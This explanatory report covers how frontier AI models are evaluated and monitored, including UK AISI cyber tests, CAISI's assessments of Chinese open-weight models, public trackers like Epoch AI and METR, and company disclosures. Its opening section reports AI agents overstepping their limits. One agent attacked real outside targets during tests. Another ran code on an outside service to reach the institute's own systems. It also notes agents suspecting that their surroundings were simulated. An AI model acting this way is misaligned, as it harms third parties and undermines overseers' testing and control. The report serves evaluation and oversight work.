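AISI partly blames its own test design. Mistakes in some task instructions made the intended solution look impossible, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even with correct instructions.

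AISI had already had a warning from an earlier test that was also impossible because of a mistake. Its cheating study, published a week before the discovery, described how a model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. AISI tightened its security after that incident but still allowed open internet access in the July test.

After July, AISI began adding stricter network controls and live monitoring. It also scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The network controls may make the tests underestimate what a model could do in a real attack, because a human attacker can use the internet freely. The institute hopes to limit this effect by restricting particular connections instead of cutting the model off completely.

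AISI also turned the incident into a test in which other AI systems simulate the internet, so the tested model cannot reach a real target. Astra acted outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly banned it. The ban therefore prevented most of this behaviour, at least in simulation.

It's less clear how far the result applies to real networks. Astra's reasoning often included the suspicion that its surroundings might be fake, which was sometimes correct. If the model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. AISI is running further experiments on how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour.

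## Chinese models and models released with open weights

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without an agreement with its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai, because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Foreign governments can therefore learn a lot about Chinese models, but usually only after release. The Chinese government learns of many models earlier, through a filing system, and publishes very little of what it receives.

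### What Chinese developers must file

The basic rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing.

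The company applies before launch to its provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the CAC. The company submits its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler local registration.

Chinese regulators mainly check what a service would tell the public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A service should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. These tests don't measure hacking ability or training compute.

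The CAC publishes the name of each filed service, the company, its province and the date. It had filed 302 services by the end of 2024. The list shows which companies may offer a product in China, but not how capable their models are.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption covers internal deployment and services sold only abroad. The measures contain no procedure for publishing weights, so a company does not have to file a model just because it uploads it to an American website, but it does have to file a Chinese chatbot that uses the same model.

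China's rules may become broader. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training and internal use, depending on how legislators write them.

### What changes when a company publishes the weights

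An outside tester who has a model's weights faces no launch deadline and can repeat a test months later with better tools. The developer cannot withdraw access or quietly change the model during testing. Kimi K3 is a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Irregular, the private security lab that also tested GPT-6 Astra, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 for its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

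Few people can do this with the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A university lab with the legal right to test the model may not have the hardware to run it.

The bigger drawback is that the tests come too late to prevent anything. In June, the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market by sending a letter to one company, but a letter could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already on thousands of private disks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that open weights also have real benefits, since users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. Some safety research also needs access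 to the weights.

Modified copies of open-weight models multiply quickly. Luong reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. That number includes only uploaded copies, and nobody can count the private ones. A monitor who has tested the original model also knows little about a copy that someone has retrained for hacking.

According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. But download counts are only a rough measure of use, because a hosting company can serve millions of users from one download.

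Many of these models have also fallen below compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 104 billion active parameters. By the 6ND formula, it would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens and reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws after about 160 trillion.

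### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

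CAISI's most detailed estimate of a lag came from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five areas and combined the scores using a method from educational testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

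DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The estimated lag is eight months because V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

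| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

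The gap comes mostly from the first three rows. DeepSeek's own report used other benchmarks, which made V4 Pro look about equal to models released only two months earlier. CAISI's evaluation is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing the results and kept the PortBench questions private, so no developer could have trained on them.

In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2 was released six months after GPT-5.2 and four months after Claude Opus 4.6. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it write exploits as an agent.

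Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave testers a short time to assess the model before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they did not say how many months K3 lags behind the best American models.

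### Objections to the method

The formula gives each model a single ability score, although models have different strengths. CAISI weights its five areas equally, so another weighting would produce a different lag. Leading models now score over 90 percent on all three mathematics tests, so these tests barely distinguish them. K3's overall hacking score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the others.

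Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. CAISI includes some historical benchmarks in its trend, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Equal token limits can also favour expensive models. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to UK AISI. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would improve the odds on steps where success is partly luck, but not on steps the model can never complete.

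Political pressure could bias CAISI's evaluations. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the institute, declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. However, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own shorter hacking tasks and also put it level with Opus 4.6, four months behind. CAISI's result is therefore unlikely to be a product of political pressure.

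### How large the gap is now

Independent estimates of the gap mostly fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for hacking. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, bases its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

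| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five areas | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
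| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, the latest | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Percentages and rankings are less useful. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 3 percent, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on the LiveBench test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Readers can't tell from those scores how long Chinese developers would need to catch up. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on another index in two months as American companies released new models.

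Measuring the lag in months also has a weakness, because it describes only past progress. If an American company makes a sudden advance, the next Chinese model may still match the American model of six months ago. The measured lag would then stay at six months, even though China could need much longer to reach the new level. AISI warns that its figures cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

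The gap has probably grown since Barry's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. In early September, the best open model trailed by three points. Part of the increase is due to Artificial Analysis switching to tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

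Two changes could also have caused a real slowdown. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers have made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware says the gap could reach nine months. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, though several leading Chinese labs deny relying on this. If the accusation is right, the lag depends partly on what American companies release, because developers need to query a model to distill it.

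### Why the American review leaves open weights out

The voluntary US review before release appears to cover only closed models. Extending it to open-weight models would do little about Chinese ones, because DeepSeek and Moonshot would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. It would therefore delay American open-weight developers but not their Chinese competitors. Closed models have also reached each new level of hacking ability first, so reviewing them can give defenders some months of warning before an open-weight model catches up.

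One objection to the exemption is that it covers the models that worry Washington most. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, names the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan is right that this leaves a gap in oversight, but a voluntary American scheme could not close it.

The exemption is harder to defend for American open-weight models, because a review before publication is the last chance for officials to step in. Some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model for review, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The government could let these developers volunteer on the same terms as everyone else.

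For Chinese models, the realistic option is fast testing after release. Just Security argues for a common set of American standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST already has the authority to issue such guidelines but cannot make them binding. The guidelines could influence which models American businesses buy, but they would not deter an attacker who had already downloaded the weights. Defenders would still depend on CAISI publishing its results on hacking ability within days, as it did with Kimi K3.

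## Public trackers that measure models from outside

Once a developer sells access to a closed model, anyone with an account can test it. A few independent groups do this for most notable releases and publish the results. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR, the non-profit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the company Artificial Analysis ranks models by test scores and cost. These groups have no legal powers, and they usually get a model on the same day as everyone else.

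Trackers start with the developer's release note and system card, which give the model's name, date and price, and the scores the developer chose to report. They then run their own benchmarks. For facts the developer keeps secret, above all training compute, they look for evidence that is harder to hide, such as chip purchases, company accounts, building permits and satellite images of data centres.

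### Repeating the developer's tests

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and reports the average with its standard error. Careful testers can still get different scores for the same model. In one case, Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 percent, plus or minus 3, which differed from the scores other groups had published. Epoch AI suspected that the testers had used different prompts and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, but other testers often don't report either.

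Claude Fable 5's classifiers also complicate testing. When they flagged a tester's question, the API returned a refusal, and the tester could score this as a failure or let Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of its tasks.

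The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, dropped such tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score covered 113 tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra's covered all 122. If Fable 5.2 had scored 60 percent on its 113 tasks (a hypothetical figure), counting the nine missing tasks as failures would lower its score to 55.6 percent, and counting them as successes would raise it to 63 percent. That 7.4-point range is wider than the 5.5-point lead OpenAI reports for Astra.

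### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, no single one can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
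- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. CAISI's formula for DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost the same, but CAISI omits the slope and fits the formula to individual tasks rather than to average scores on whole benchmarks.

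A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. This matters because most scores are missing. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does, using two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4:

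| Model's score on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models well if their ability is close to its difficulty. A model needs only about 13 more points to raise its ARC-AGI score from 20 to 80 percent, compared with 35 points on WeirdML, so WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

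The formula depends only on differences, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and an index score of 160 has meaning only relative to other scores. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability*, a critique that compares the index to IQ, rightly objects that this equality comes from the modelling assumptions. Converting points into months of recent progress partly avoids the problem, because only points near the frontier then need to be comparable with one another.

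### Error bars and biases

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of values that plausibly fit the data. For each model, it publishes the average and a 90 percent credible interval. If the assumptions are right, there is a 90 percent chance that the model's true value lies inside the interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed.

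In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, which used an earlier method of calculating the intervals, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Fable 5 held the record, but the intervals overlapped too much for anyone to be confident that it was the better model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max averaged 143.8, with an interval reaching up to 157.8.

The intervals leave out some kinds of error. Developers may publish only flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and some evidence suggests that those releasing open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

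*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index also uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings testers tried. This suits a monitor who wants to know what a model can do at its best, but it favors popular models, which more people test in more ways.

Like CAISI's ability score, the index reduces each model's performance to one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166 overall, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to monitoring for models that could speed up AI research.

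### What five points mean

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter two days later, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 174 points, five more than the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The conversion to time is simple:

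5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about four months

Fable 5.2 was therefore ahead of Astra by about as much as the frontier normally moves in four months. Anthropic released it 67 days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, so the record rose about twice as fast as usual in that period. But two models are too few to establish a new trend.

From the September data, Epoch AI projected that a record-setting model in the week of 12 November would score 168.0, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval, a level expected around April 2027 on the old trend. The score was unusually high but still consistent with that trend.

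Scores published on different dates can't be compared reliably. Lee gave Astra's score as 166, and the November newsletter gave it as 169. Epoch AI fits all models together, so new results can change the score of a model nobody has retested. Subtracting Lee's 166 from 174 would give a gap of eight points, or nearly seven months of progress, instead of four points. Older models' scores also change. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, starts its record in March 2023 with GPT-4 at 122, while the September table lists that version at 126.

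Monitors would especially like to catch a sudden acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues tested their method for this on simulated data in which the pace of progress doubled. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months if progress sped up across all models, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just below the twofold change they were looking for. Such an alarm is a good reason to investigate, but it is too unreliable to trigger any action automatically.

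High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to picture than an index score because it is expressed in human working time. AISI's cyber time horizon uses the same unit, but METR's measure covers more than hacking. A model should succeed half the time on tasks that take people as long as its 50 percent horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

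METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times.
2. It connects the model to tools and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each of the real tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in total.
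4. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete a three-hour task 80 percent of the time. METR also publishes this 80 percent horizon, which is more useful to anyone who has to rely on the result.

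The professionals usually start a task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, so a 12-hour horizon probably equals less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. Most tasks are also clearly specified and can be scored automatically, and models do worse on messier work.

As of August 2026, the latest update listed on METR's page was from 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table lists published horizons alongside scores from the September index. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The last column applies that rule starting from GPT-5.

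| Model | Index score | Published 50% horizon | Horizon predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.3 hours | (starting point) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | About 12 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | No score in the September data | At least 16 hours | None |

The figures for the last three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Horizons have grown much faster than the rule predicts, so the index is a poor way to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. For Fable 5.2, at 174 points, the rule predicts a horizon of about 64 hours when starting from GPT-5 and about 168 hours when starting from Opus 4.6.

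### When models outgrow the tasks

To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, its success-rate curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest task, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that point by many hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and gives only a lower limit for Mythos Preview.

Models quickly became able to complete most of METR's tasks. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already reported that the latest models failed few of the tasks. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

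Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but timing them is expensive. A month-long task means paying at least one expert for a month, and that person might fail. METR already estimates how long some tasks take and could do so for more of them, but the resulting horizon would be less certain.

Analysis choices also affect the results. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 without any new tests, according to Metavert.

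METR's evaluations are also slow. Each takes at least one or two weeks, and METR lacks the staff to test every model. In August, its page still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The time horizon remains the best public measure for explaining how far models have come, but the index and commercial rankings are more useful for spotting a new record in the week a model is released.

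### Artificial Analysis and a disagreement about the leader

Artificial Analysis runs its own set of tests and combines the scores into an Intelligence Index. It often publishes results on release day, and it reports what each model costs to run. Old and new scores are hard to compare after it changes the tests, so Epoch AI's method is better for tracking trends over several years.

In November, the two trackers had different models in first place before Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points on that index, and GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI's previous leader, had about 57. A law or agreement that defined the frontier by a public ranking would have to name the ranking, and companies would then have a reason to train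 for its tests.

The cost data show how fast a capability spreads. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI released Sol on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's system card. Epoch AI's index would show that the two models have similar scores, but it would not show that many more people could now afford to use that capability heavily.

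### Estimating compute that nobody has disclosed

Outsiders can often make a decent estimate of an open-weight model's training compute with the 6ND formula, because they can count the parameters and the developer often states how much data it used. This is much harder for closed models. A contributor to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that little compute data exists for them, especially for recent ones.

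One method estimates a data centre's power capacity from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the visible cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can handle. Permits for backup generators and filings with electricity companies provide a check on the estimate. Epoch AI publishes databases of AI data centres and chip sales as part of a growing set of public data tools. Its 2025 impact report counted four new tools in a year.

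Suppose a site supplies 100 megawatts to its computers, and each H100 chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The site can then power about 71,000 chips. If a company trained a model on all of them for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed, the run would use about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The outsider knows the power fairly well but has to guess the rest:

| Assumption | Low | High |
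|---|---|---|
| Share of the site used for this run | 25% | 100% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 50% |
| Resulting training compute | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The high estimate is 13 times the low one. Both exceed the EU's threshold, but the American states' threshold of 10^26 lies between them, so the outsider could not tell whether California's law covered the model. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer's own estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. Spending figures help only a little, because a company's accounts combine the costs of training, experiments and serving customers.

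A second method works backwards from test scores. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. An outsider can measure C and solve for F, but has to guess b. On the paper's scale, frontier models' b rises by about 0.297 a year and k averages 0.168, so a year of better methods raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. An outsider who wrongly assumed that a secretive company's methods were a year out of date would therefore overestimate its compute sixfold.

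Even that factor is uncertain, because the values of k come from only three families of Meta's Llama models and the plausible saving from one year of progress ranges from none to fiftyfold. Test scores are therefore the weaker of the two methods for checking whether a model has passed a legal threshold.

Satellite images of data centres can give outsiders a rough upper limit on what a company could train there, long before any benchmark result. A company can keep a model off the market, but it can't easily hide a building site that takes many months to complete. The images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

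### What release dates alone can show

Some useful monitoring requires no tests. GovAI studied 375 releases by comparing when models became available in the United States, the EU and Britain, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15 percent in Britain and 26 percent in the EU.

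GovAI counted 68 cases, which matches those percentages only if a model held back in both places counts twice. It tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, and the remaining three had no stated cause.

Euronews (2026) presented the study as evidence that EU data protection rules are stalling the adoption of AI, but the study's dates show only that a model arrived late. The reasons have to come from other sources, often the companies, which may find it convenient to blame a regulator.

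The delays rarely affected the best models. Britain never waited for a model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European developers could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans.

From January to May 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or Britain late. The result is correct but easy to misread, because it excludes models that developers gave only to selected organisations in those months, such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind. The data also end twelve days before the US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline. GovAI noted both developments and suggested that American security concerns may now restrict European access more than European regulation does. A tracker could test this only by knowing which organisations have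 each restricted model and where they are, and developers publish only part of those lists.

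## What companies disclose, how they respond to rivals, and evaluators inside the companies

A developer knows much of what trackers have to estimate, such as how much compute it used, when its staff began using a model and who has access. State laws and the EU's Code of Practice make companies disclose some of this, and the companies decide how much more to publish. Companies study each other's releases, and some have written rules that let them relax their precautions after a competitor moves first. Since October 2026, a few outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to a more limited arrangement.

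### What a system card reports and leaves out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both give results for hacking, biology and the model's tendency to misbehave, and both draw on outside experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write several of the biology tests for Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders, according to hugobowne's *SecureBio*, an online index to the card.

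The cards include some unflattering material, such as Anthropic's early worries about Mythos Preview and Apollo Research's doubts about how much its tests of Astra showed.

For regulators, the most important omission from company disclosures is training compute, because without it outsiders can't check whether a model has passed a legal threshold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

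Some safety evidence is missing from public documents too. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. The public can't check METR's conclusions against the same evidence.

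A card can also go out of date. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company updates its report to EU regulators if something materially undermines its case that a model is safe, such as a serious incident. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI published Astra's card 56 days after GPT-5.6's general release, so a model may no longer be OpenAI's most capable by its first six-month review.

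Several groups compare disclosures across companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* checked whether seven developers had reported an uplift trial, a test of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Only Anthropic had. Its participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people. A trial that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a smaller but still dangerous effect.

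Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a much wider range of topics, including ordinary business practices as well as dangers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, cites help pages and a system card as evidence that Anthropic lets website owners identify and block its web crawler. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a company is open about risk. The average company scored about 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before.

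*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Companies would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. This would make cards more useful than just adding pages would. For example, readers know how much refusals affected Astra's laboratory score only because OpenAI reported the score with and without them.

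### How rivals watch one another

A company can usually test a competitor's model by buying access like any other customer. Anthropic tested other developers' models in June to defend Claude Fable 5. Such tests can have serious consequences. A report from Amazon, which builds its own models, led the government to act against Fable 5.

Rivals have also tested each other's models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in August 2025 and found that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic argued that companies should exchange findings because no single team could think of every useful test.

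Without an agreement, a rival can test only the product on sale, with its safeguards in place. Large-scale automated testing can also look like distillation, which developers try to detect and block.

The companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI's framework lists the forum as one source of advice on which risks to assess. These exchanges help companies fix shared problems, but they aren't public.

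### How one release can lower another company's standard

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff began using Mythos Preview. The company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

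Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

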